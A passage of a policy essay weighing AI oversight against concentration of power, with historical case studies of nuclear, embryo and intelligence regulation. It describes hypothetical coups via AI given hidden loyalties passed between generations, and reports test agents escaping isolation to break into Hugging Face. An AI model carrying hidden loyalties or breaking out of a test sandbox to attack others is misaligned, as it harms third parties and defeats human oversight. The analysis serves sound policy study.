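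In his reply to the critic, Kokotajlo conceded that Plan A "would still work OK" without the ban and with much more inference under zero data retention, though he evidently prefers the original version. He thus doesn't regard the two parts that most restrict users as essential to controlling superintelligence. In another comment in the same discussion, a defender of the plan accepted that open-weight models would probably let terrorists engineer pandemics eventually, and hoped that better biological defences would prevent the worst. Anyone who wants both strong oversight and private use of AI could therefore accept the chip deal and reject the two restrictive parts, but would have to rely more on vaccines and other defences.

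### Who would settle disputes?

The critic's first objection is that Plan A sets out how governments can watch and threaten each other but not how they should decide what to prohibit. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators approve, but American regulators want a ban because they can no longer test everything a model will learn. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. In general, governments ban a practice when a majority of countries, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

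A treaty normally limits this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, for example, is supposed to keep the stronger country from always dictating the outcome. Plan A has no such procedure, and if the presidents failed to settle a dispute, each side could end up destroying the other's compute. The critic thinks governments would be reluctant to sign on those terms. Radar can detect a nuclear missile, but governments would have to identify a dangerous AI project by relying on experts who often disagree. A country that depended less on AI might also trigger the destruction to weaken its rival.

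Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include. He thinks governments that can see each other's research would do better than governments that can't, even if they have to improvise, and he invited the critic to propose a better institution. His reply is reasonable as an argument about preventing a race, but it is less satisfactory on accountability. A company whose research the presidents ban, or a country with little bargaining power, would have no forum that could demand reasons for the decision and reverse it. American companies could still challenge their own regulator in court, but the D.C. Circuit's deference to the Pentagon suggests that judges might hesitate to interfere with an agreement with China that the president called vital to national security.

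The critic also doubts that China would feel weak enough to accept such an invasive deal, because the American lead in AI is perhaps eight months and China leads in many other industries. Kokotajlo agrees that China would have less reason to take part if it caught up, but thinks the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

### The neighbouring plan

Thane, a commenter on the critique, thinks that better drafting can't solve these problems. Thane argues that for any plan that makes AI safe while spreading power, there is another that differs only in leaving power with the people who carry it out, and that those people would always find it rational to choose the second plan. Thane's example is Plan A without zero data retention. China might sign a deal to avoid falling behind the United States, but that motive gives it no reason to protect anyone's privacy. Thane concludes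 that only Plan S can avoid a concentration of power.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a government that believed superintelligence was coming would leave it in private hands. The Defense Production Act already gives the US president considerable power over industry, and a candidate who promised to take over unpopular AI companies might do well in an election.

Thane is right that governments could adopt some parts of Plan A and drop others. But it is an exaggeration to say that they would always do so. By the same reasoning, no government would ever obey a constitution, because officials can usually gain something by breaking it. Many governments do obey, often because officials can't break the rules without the cooperation of people who would lose by it. So the risk differs from one part of the plan to another:

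| Part of the plan | Who would lose if governments dropped it | Could they prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual inspection and the common capability limit | The rival government | Yes, by threatening to end the deal |
| Published research | The public, smaller companies and other countries | Partly, but the United States and China could agree to show research only to each other |
| Compute for other countries | Those countries | Only if they host data centres or supply something essential |
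| Zero data retention | Users | Only through courts, elections or technical barriers |

Rivalry between the two governments would protect the parts of the plan that each needs for its own security. It would do little to protect users, because the United States loses nothing when China reads Chinese citizens' conversations. Thane's argument is therefore much stronger against the privacy rules than against the plan as a whole.

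Kokotajlo answered that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a group of governments that included some real democracies would be far better than a single global dictator. He is right, and his answer also applies to Plan S, which could go wrong if governments stopped private companies but continued their own research in secret. A halt would leave governments with less powerful AI to misuse, but inspectors would still need to check that the halt was real.

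A legislature could make it harder to switch to a worse plan by passing the whole plan as a single law. Under that law, the inspection powers and the ban on open-weight models would lapse automatically if the government suspended the privacy or publication rules. This would deal with Alexander's fear that a government would enact only the parts it liked, but it wouldn't stop officials from breaking the privacy rules in secret.

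Technical barriers would help with secret violations. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system, similar to Cankaya and colleagues' cable devices, that records traffic and checks random samples of it on computers cut off from outside networks. If opening the records also required separate keys from the company, a judge and an independent auditor, no agency could read them alone. The auditors could come from countries whose own officials used the same data centre, since they would have a selfish reason to look for spying. But random checks require stored records, which conflicts with zero data retention, and this may be why the strictest privacy tier is so small. Legislators would have to decide how much unverified computing to tolerate in exchange for privacy.

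If governments refused to make companies publish their research, outside auditors could provide some of the same oversight. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the AI evaluation organisation METR, supports placing assessors inside companies, but warns that anything short of full transparency would make it harder to know whether to trust powerful AI systems.

All these barriers depend on voters caring enough to defend them, and Thane is very pessimistic about that. Voters would have the best chance of protecting them before the inspected data centres became essential to the economy. After that, an opposition party that wanted to restore a privacy rule might have to plan its campaign on computers the government could read.

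## Who gains power if AI is not overseen

Kokotajlo defended Plan A by comparing it with the alternatives, most of which he thought would bring more surveillance. People who argue that overseeing AI leads to authoritarian control often leave out this comparison, describing what officials could do with the power to inspect or halt AI but not what company heads, presidents and generals could do with AI that no outsider inspects. Some researchers expect that without oversight a handful of people could take over a country. Others think oversight itself would concentrate power, and that letting as many people as possible have capable AI is safer.

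### The power to refuse

When President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea in 2024, some members of the security forces hesitated, which helped defeat him. A ruler who wants to seize a parliament or arrest critics needs soldiers and officials to carry out the orders, and every ruler needs workers to keep the economy running. Tom Davidson told Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders. He added that officials would probably delay carrying out an order of doubtful legality, such as one to begin mass surveillance.

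Scott Alexander argues on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that would-be tyrants in democracies fail mainly because they need labourers and soldiers, who believe in democratic rule. If AI systems could replace these people by farming, building and fighting, a ruler could ignore strikes and mutinies.

Surveillance is a simple example. Suppose one secret policeman can follow the conversations of 20 people. Watching 50 million people would take 2.5 million policemen, any of whom could warn a target or talk to a journalist. With software, the same work might take only a few thousand engineers and officers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance, while accepting that AI does not create authoritarian practices. In Mann's terms, rulers would gain infrastructural power without having to bargain with the people who used to supply it.

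*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because a regime can't imprison a disloyal AI agent the way it can a disloyal officer, and because automation would leave it with many redundant and angry citizens. This may be right if nobody learns to make AI reliably obedient. But an insecure regime can still do enormous harm, and angry citizens have less influence once the government doesn't need them as workers or soldiers.

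### Three routes to a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain how a small group could seize power even in an established democracy, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and can control robots that replace soldiers. In April 2025 they described this as far beyond the AI of the time. They identify three dangers:

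- Loyalty to one leader: a president insists that military AI obey both the law and the commander-in-chief, and the designers don't settle which comes first. In a crisis, the robots follow an illegal order.
- Hidden loyalties: the head of an AI company replaces its engineers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until the army buys the result.
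- Exclusive access: a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI for themselves. They use it to hack the army's robots, design weapons in secret or plan a political takeover.

Plotters might not need control of the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene. Hidden loyalties would have been hard to build into AI systems in 2025, because AI development took many skilled people who might have noticed. Automating AI research would remove most of those people from the process.

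A leader could also weaken democracy without robots, by using superior AI to win elections, find legal loopholes and prosecute opponents selectively. Governments that rely on oil revenue are often less accountable because they depend less on taxpayers. Forethought suggests that revenue from taxing AI companies could have the same effect.

The case rests on reasoning and hypothetical scenarios, since nobody has yet carried out such a coup. It also partly supports people who fear oversight. If a government put all frontier development into a single project for safety, outside experts would fall behind and could no longer check its models reliably. Forethought therefore advises against a single project unless other dangers make it necessary.

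### Which safeguards are forms of oversight?

Forethought proposes many safeguards, several of which give somebody the power to inspect or restrict AI:

| Safeguard | Who would apply it | Is it oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup | Developers | Only of their own products, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Audit models for hidden loyalties, with access to code and training data | Preferably independent auditors | Yes, by inspection |
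| Require government supervision of powerful weapons research | Several government bodies | Yes, by restricting development |
| Divide command of military AI among several officials, with a possible court veto | Governments and courts | Yes, by restricting use |
| Report what internal models can do | Developers, to staff, officials and legislators from all major parties | No, but overseers need the information |
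| Buy military AI from several independent suppliers | Governments | No, but it limits any one supplier's power |
| Share capable AI with other groups | Developers | No, but it limits exclusive access |

A leader planning a coup would try to remove these safeguards. Forethought hopes that other powerful people would resist, and that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy opportunity. It also notes that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can get around this by punishing the supplier and buying from a more compliant one. Contract terms are a much stronger safeguard if the law requires every supplier to include them.

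Alexander doubts that dividing military command would be enough. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve orders, they could still agree to rule together. That is possible, but it would be harder than one person seizing power alone. If each of three people had an independent 10% chance of joining a plot, the chance that all three would join would be 0.1%. Dividing command helps less if two of them owe their jobs to the third.

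Alexander would prefer to make AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself, so that they would refuse to join a coup. Someone would still have to decide what these soldiers should do if a court and a president disagreed about who had won an election. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests another option, in which countries insist that even their adversaries keep humans in control of military systems. Each country would have to give up some speed, which makes such an agreement difficult during an arms race.

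### The case for spreading AI widely

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, made an early case for openness in his reply to the 2023 paper on frontier regulation that Brian Chau also attacked. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues as follows:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm.
2. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep the full model private and offer the public a restricted service.
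3. People with the full model can adapt it and use it to build better ones, so their advantage grows.
4. Everyone else who wants power will try to steal the model, train their own or get a job where they can use one.
5. A licensing board that decided who could build such models might become the most powerful group in the world.

The problem in Howard's third step would also arise without licensing. Companies can keep their best models private for commercial reasons, and repealing a safety law wouldn't force them to release them. His argument therefore works better against a ban on open-weight models than against inspecting companies that keep theirs closed.

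The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also prefer defences that limit the damage from misuse (resilience) to limits on who has the technology (nonproliferation). Howard cites their list of five risks that could follow if only a handful of companies could build the best AI. Because everyone would depend on the same few models, a single security flaw could affect everybody, and people could get the same bad decision from every organisation they dealt with. The companies could also set the limits of acceptable speech, influence people's opinions and capture their regulators.

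Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. He calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", or d/acc. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that free societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easier, he expects either constant danger or a strongman who offers protection and then stays in power. He rejects both Bostrom's freedom tag and the view that spreading AI is enough by itself.

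If someone published a model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus, Howard would secure the equipment needed to make the virus, such as benchtop DNA printers, and let researchers use equally capable models to find other weaknesses. Buterin would rely on air filters, cheap virus tests and rapid vaccine production. In a pandemic he imagines for 2042, widespread filtering has already slowed the virus, and it disappears after 60% of people follow advice to wear masks when a tester detects it and to stay at home if they are infected.

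Such defences still involve public authority. An inspector would have to check the DNA printers, and Howard wants companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Buterin would make users and developers liable for harm, and perhaps owners whose equipment an AI hijacked to cause a catastrophe. Owners would then have a strong reason to secure their computers, although some would pay for attacks they had tried to prevent. Like Nielsen's proposed tax on AI companies, liability would do little to deter someone set on causing a catastrophe.

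If liability weren't enough, Buterin would support a "soft pause". Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed a permit each week. If any of them refused, the world's available compute could fall by 90–99% for a year or two. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a 90% cut would offset about two years of progress and a 99% cut about four.

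The permit would cover every industrial chip or none, so a government couldn't easily exempt its own army. Buterin thinks this matters because militaries are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and safety laws usually exempt them. But the scheme is itself a strong form of oversight, and any one of the three bodies could stop industrial AI everywhere.

Buterin calls liability and the soft pause temporary measures because he expects a task that requires a supercomputer today to run on a laptop within five years. That timeline looks too short for training, since the 13,000-chip run in the earlier example would still need dozens of H100s after five years at the threefold rate. If the number of chips needed fell faster, there would be less time to build defences.

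### How concentrated is AI?

How concentrated AI development appears depends on whether one looks at the leading models or at those slightly behind. By April 2025, according to Forethought, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard for GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. One reason is that few organisations can afford the training costs. Howard put the cost of GPT-4 at around $100 million, and Forethought cites a 2024 estimate that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027.

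Catching up later is much cheaper. Buterin cites a training cost of $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, though this covers the final run and not the research behind it. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a $1 billion run would cost about $330 million a year later and $37 million after three years, assuming that chip prices stay the same and followers know the methods.

Open-weight models have kept up better than the cost of building frontier models might suggest. In July 2023 Howard ranked the best ones alongside second-tier commercial models, below GPT-4. Three years later Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, approached the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

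Comparing released models can understate the leaders' advantage, because companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson thinks companies might eventually keep their best models for research on even better AI. He also cites Claude Mythos, which Anthropic initially withheld from wide release because it was so good at hacking. Such caution may be sensible, but he warns it could leave an extremely powerful technology with a few hundred or a few thousand people.

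The progress of open-weight models may also depend on access to the leading companies' models. Some developers improve their models by training them on the outputs of better ones, a method called distillation. If the leading companies stopped offering their best models to customers, open-weight developers would lose those outputs and might fall further behind.

A short lag makes it harder for one group to dominate the rest, but it gives defenders less time. If open-weight models were nine months behind, a software company that needed one month to fix a vulnerability could finish long before attackers had an open model capable of finding it. But a vaccination programme that needed two years would finish 15 months too late. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries in the company's July 2026 statement on open-weight models that attackers could quickly make pandemic viruses from widely available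 materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Defences installed in advance, like Buterin's air filters, would help, but somebody has to pay for them before the threat is obvious.

K3's release turned this into a political dispute. PPC Land (2026) reports that parts of the Trump administration considered restrictions on Chinese models. Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defended open-weight models. By early August, 235 companies had signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The letter warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't examine. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei said the company had never sought a ban but wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

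Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells chips to people who run open-weight models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Testing models before release is a reasonable compromise because it leaves harmless models unrestricted and takes place while dangerous ones can still be withheld.

### What the Hugging Face attack means for openness

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

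The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that the attack counts against keeping AI in a "walled garden", since it came from a closed laboratory. The attack does show that a closed model isn't automatically safe. OpenAI's agents also harmed another company during an internal test, which challenges Howard's claim that developing a model can't be harmful because models do harm only in use. Howard could reply that a test is a kind of use, but rules about use would then have to cover what developers do inside their own data centres.

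The attack doesn't show that open-weight agents would be safer. OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, but if thousands of people were running agents with similar skills on their own computers, no company could stop them all. Still, the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, which supports Howard's view that outsiders need good tools to defend themselves. The case gives a reason both to inspect developers and to strengthen possible targets.

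### Who could stop an abuse?

Concentrating AI and spreading it can both be dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the outcome depends on whether people can contest decisions and correct mistakes. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose checks and balances among the public, the state, businesses and AI systems, which they treat as a separate source of power. The table applies the same concern to four arrangements:

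| Arrangement | A likely abuse | Who could stop it | When they might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company control | An executive gives models a hidden loyalty | The board, employees or rival companies | AI has replaced the employees, or rivals are too far behind to detect the loyalty |
| Executive control | A president uses AI against opponents | Officials, soldiers, judges, legislators or voters | AI has replaced the officials and soldiers, or judges defer to the president |
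| Accountable public oversight | A regulator protects a favoured company or punishes a critic | Courts, legislators, independent auditors or voters | They lack information, expertise or time |
| Wide diffusion | A small group uses a copied model in an attack | Defenders with similar AI, suppliers of scarce materials or the police | The attack works faster than the defence |

Real systems mix these arrangements. The White House accord of September 2026, for example, adds outside auditors to company control but is voluntary. Companies may also resist executive control because they lose customers under it. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies a government approves (quoted in Willison, June 2026).

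Accountable oversight gives outsiders legal power over both companies and the executive, but it may be slow. Davidson thinks AI could make technological and political events unfold ten times faster, so a six-month parliamentary inquiry would be like one that takes five years today. He considers it extremely dangerous to respond by letting a trusted leader decide quickly. He would rather have AI systems gather information and negotiate options for democratic institutions, with people still making the final decisions. Legislators would then need a way to check the loyalties of their AI advisers, preferably by using models from several independent developers.

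## Nuclear power, embryo research and intelligence agencies as test cases

Legislators have supervised dangerous technologies and secretive agencies before. Since the Second World War, democracies have given officials strong powers over nuclear materials, human embryos and private communications. Some critics of nuclear power predicted that it would lead to a police state, and US intelligence agencies did spy on Americans for decades. None of these cases closely matches AI, but each has a long record, which plans like Plan A lack.

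### Machines that need obedience

The idea that some machines need authoritarian rule is older than AI. Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, wrote "On Authority" in 1872 against anarchists who wanted to abolish all authority. One of his examples is a cotton mill, where a single steam engine drives the machines and everyone has to keep the same hours. The workers may settle disputes through a delegate or a majority vote, but each must then submit to the result. Engels therefore thought that such questions "are settled in an authoritarian way", and that abolishing authority in large-scale industry would mean abolishing industry.

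An anarchist reply to Engels, also called *On Authority*, objects that by his reasoning people obey their hunger when they eat. The objection is fair, because Engels treats a physical constraint and a boss's order as the same thing. He also counts a majority vote as authoritarian, but however strict a mill's timetable is, the mill isn't under authoritarian control if its workers can vote out the manager.

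The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), distinguished a strong version of the idea, that a technology can't work without a particular political arrangement, from a weaker one, that it is only highly compatible with that arrangement. Winner also asked whether the arrangement stays inside the technical system or spreads to the society around it. For example, a ship's crew may have to obey the captain instantly in a storm but still be free to vote against the government at home.

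Winner's example of the strong version is the atomic bomb. He thought only a rigid, closed chain of command could control it, under any kind of government. Unearned's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a summary of the essay, applies this remark to nuclear power, but Winner made it about the bomb. He added that democracies must keep the secrecy and obedience used to control the bomb from spreading to the rest of political life.

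The same test is useful for AI. A company that trains a dangerous model may need locked rooms, security checks and strict rules about who can copy its files. The threat to democracy grows if those rules apply to people outside the company, or if no outsider can question the people who enforce them.

Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* that philosophers have applied Winner's question too narrowly, to single devices and their immediate effects. The main political danger of nuclear power came from the fuel supply, not the reactor.

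### The plutonium police state

Most power reactors run on uranium that nobody can turn directly into a bomb, but the used fuel contains plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate. In the 1970s, many governments expected uranium to run short, so they planned a "plutonium economy" based on fast breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume. Lorries and trains would have carried tonnes of plutonium between plants every year.

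Bookkeeping alone couldn't have kept plutonium safe. Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The possible error is 80 kg, and international inspectors treat about 8 kg as enough for a bomb. A thief might take enough for several bombs without the loss showing in the accounts, so the plant would have to monitor its workers too.

Winner quotes a 1975 article in an American law journal in which Russell Ayres expected pressure to remove the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive. Ayres thought that if anyone stole plutonium, the case for "literally turning the country upside down to get it back" would be overwhelming. The journalist Robert Jungk attacked the nuclear industry more broadly in his book *Der Atomstaat* (1977), arguing that it would have to treat its workers and opponents as security risks.

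Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution gave the most careful version of the argument in 1976, in a report named after its chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers. The commissioners worried less about existing security measures than about those that might follow once the country depended on plutonium for its electricity. After one serious incident, the government might demand surveillance that the public would previously have rejected, and by then the country would need the reactors too much to avoid it by shutting them down. The commissioners advised against relying on plutonium unless there was no reasonable alternative.

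West Germany soon had a real case in Klaus Traube, a senior manager at the company building a breeder reactor at Kalkar. The domestic intelligence service suspected him of links to terrorists and tapped his phone. Around New Year 1976, its officers secretly entered his house and hid a microphone. The service also passed its suspicions to the industry, and Traube, who had done nothing wrong, lost his job. The magazine *Der Spiegel* revealed the story in 1977. The interior minister, Werner Maihofer, stayed in office through the scandal but resigned the following year after further security failures.

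The Traube affair partly supports the prediction. Officials feared what an innocent man might do with nuclear material, so they spied on him outside the plant, even in his home. But West Germany was also fighting a left-wing terrorist group at the time, so nuclear power wasn't the only cause. Journalists and members of parliament could still force the minister to explain himself, but only after Traube had been spied on.

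The larger prediction never had a proper test, because governments abandoned most of their plans for a plutonium economy. President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States in 1977, and Congress stopped funding the main American breeder project in 1983. Germany finished its breeder reactor at Kalkar but never started it. Uranium had turned out to be more plentiful than planners expected, and breeders were expensive.

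France comes closest to a test. It has separated roughly ten tonnes of plutonium a year and sent it across the country under armed escort to make reactor fuel. The authorities keep details of the shipments secret, but French voters can still remove their government, so handling plutonium on this scale doesn't require a police state. But the plans of the 1970s involved far more plutonium, in many more countries.

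Civilian nuclear power gives firmer evidence about strong regulators. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. The owner could contest the order, and Congress could question the commissioners. Congress had created the commission in 1974 partly because the previous agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which gave it a reason to overlook safety problems.

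### Embryo research in Britain

In 1978, doctors in England delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Many people feared that scientists would grow embryos to a late stage, clone humans or create human-animal hybrids. Some objected to any research that destroyed an embryo, while scientists feared that Parliament would ban useful work.

In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry. Two years later her committee recommended that licensed scientists be allowed to study an embryo for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point the primitive streak appears, a faint line that marks where the body will form. Three of the 16 members opposed all embryo research. In 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill to ban it, but its opponents used up the time available and the bill never became law.

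After five more years of argument, Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, to license and inspect clinics and laboratories. Keeping an embryo past the limit carries up to ten years in prison, and unlicensed research carries up to two. Neither the chair nor the deputy chair may be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and people from these professions must make up less than half of the other members, so scientists can advise the regulator without controlling it.

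Courts have also checked the Authority's decisions. In 1997 the Court of Appeal told it to reconsider its refusal to let a widow, Diane Blood, take her late husband's sperm abroad for treatment, and the Authority reversed its decision. The court could examine the refusal because the Authority had given reasons for it, as Bovens's account of accountability requires.

The Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, but cloning produces one without it. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the Act didn't cover cloned embryos. Within three weeks Parliament passed an emergency law against reproductive cloning, and higher courts later decided that the Act had covered cloned embryos after all. So a narrow definition can work if legislators are prepared to act quickly when somebody finds a gap.

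Parliament kept the most contentious decisions for itself. Mitochondria supply cells with energy, and faults in them can cause fatal inherited diseases. By the early 2010s, scientists could replace a mother's faulty mitochondria with healthy ones from a donor's egg, which also gives the child a small amount of the donor's DNA. The regulator organised several scientific reviews. In 2012 it ran a public consultation with workshops, a representative survey, open meetings and a questionnaire, and concluded that there was broad support for the technique.

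When the government consulted on draft rules in 2014, however, most respondents were opposed. They had chosen to take part, so they weren't a representative sample, and the consultation wasn't binding. Parliament decided the matter by a free vote, in which parties don't tell their members how to vote. The Commons approved the technique by 382 votes to 128 in February 2015, and the Lords agreed. The Authority still has to approve treatment for each patient. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born after the procedure.

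British embryo regulation is a strong counterexample to the claim that strict control of a technology is always authoritarian. It has criminal penalties and inspections, but the people it regulates can challenge decisions, and Parliament can change the rules. It is a weaker answer to Bostrom, because the regulator can make mistakes without causing a catastrophe. In 2002, for example, it emerged that a clinic in Leeds had used the wrong man's sperm, and an official inquiry later found faults in the regulator's inspections. The mistake seriously affected the families, but it didn't endanger anyone else.

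The 14-day rule was also easy to obey for a long time, because scientists couldn't keep embryos alive for close to 14 days until 2016, when two teams reached 12 or 13. In 2024 the Authority proposed extending the limit to 28 days, a change Parliament would have to approve.

### American intelligence agencies

The American agencies had much less supervision than British embryologists. In 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church after newspapers reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spied on Americans. The committee found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters. For 30 years, telegraph companies had given the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors copies of millions of international telegrams. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. All this happened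 in a country with elections, courts and a free press, but most of the people who could have stopped it knew nothing about it.

Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees and passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The Act generally requires officials to get a judge's approval before wiretapping someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. A special court considers the requests in secret and usually hears only the government's side. This procedure is tolerable for a single wiretap, because warning the target would defeat the purpose, but it is much more dangerous when the court has to decide what a law means for the whole population.

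After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the court accepted that practically every American's phone records were relevant. The NSA collected records of who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme by leaking a court order that required Verizon to hand over its call records.

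Secrecy had disabled nearly every check on the programme:

- The court had approved the programme repeatedly but didn't write a full opinion explaining why it was legal until after the leak.
- Members of Congress could read classified briefings but couldn't discuss them with voters. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, falsely told Senator Ron Wyden in public that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans.
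- Citizens couldn't sue effectively. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that it affected them. The leaked order gave Verizon's customers that proof about their phone records.

The overseers could act once the facts were public. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, found the NSA's bulk collection of phone records illegal, as PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2026) recounts. The board could not identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court also ruled against the programme in 2015, and Congress ended bulk collection a few weeks later. Under the new system, phone companies kept the records,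 and the NSA had to ask for those linked to particular numbers. In 2018 the agency deleted the records it had received under this system because it had no right to some of them. It then stopped using the system.

This history supports the claim that strong surveillance powers tend to escape control. It also shows that a democracy can take some of them back, although that required a contractor to break the law.

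### A watchdog with one member

According to Lawfare, the oversight board began inside the White House, where the president could remove its members at will. Congress made it independent in 2007. On 27 January 2025 President Trump fired its Democratic members, leaving too few members to open new investigations.

Two of the fired board members sued, alleging that the only purpose of the firings was to deprive the board of a quorum and Congress of information, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour in May. He wrote that the power to fire members in this way would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The D.C. Circuit (2025)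 then suspended his order.

Legal protection for independent watchdogs has since weakened. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court reversed a ruling in favour of a Federal Trade Commission member whom Trump had fired. The board members' lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in November that their case was different because Congress had moved the board out of the president's office and deleted a key clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) warns that the outcome could also affect other agencies.

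The board continued to publish, and in April 2026 its staff issued a report on Section 702, the most important surveillance power then before Congress. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) described it as a strong case for renewing the law. The Cato Institute dismissed it as a "solo publication" by the one remaining member, who had been a senior Justice Department official in Trump's first term. A board spokesperson answered that rules adopted in 2024, when the board had a quorum, allow staff reports without one, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

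Some facts in the PCLOB staff report are encouraging. For example, independent advisers must now take part in the surveillance court's annual review of Section 702, so the judges no longer hear only from the government. But the public can't tell what the dismissed board members would have criticised, and the remaining member knows that the president can probably dismiss her too.

### A law that expired without stopping

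Section 702 lets the government make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. If a target writes to an American, the American's messages end up in the database too, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant.

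Officials credit the programme with helping to disrupt possible terrorist attacks and find the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri, according to LEX 18's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. FBI analysts have also misused it to search for information on racial justice protesters and people connected with the 2021 Capitol riot. A letter by civil society groups, reported in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, says they also searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Investigators inside the government found many of these searches, and the public learned about them when officials released court opinions. The oversight worked to some extent, though often years late.

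By the FBI's own figures, its searches for Americans' data fell about 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, which suggests a big improvement. The 2025 figure was 34% higher than the previous year's 5,518, though the intelligence director's office described it as "slightly increased".

The official count may also be incomplete. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, reasons or records, according to WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The court still approved another year of surveillance. The agencies didn't log this use of the filters as searches, so it could be left out of audits and the annual count, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out. FBI director Kash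 Patel has claimed that more than 99% of the bureau's searches follow the rules, but that figure means little if it covers only the searches the FBI logged. Officials missed the 13 September deadline for releasing the ruling.

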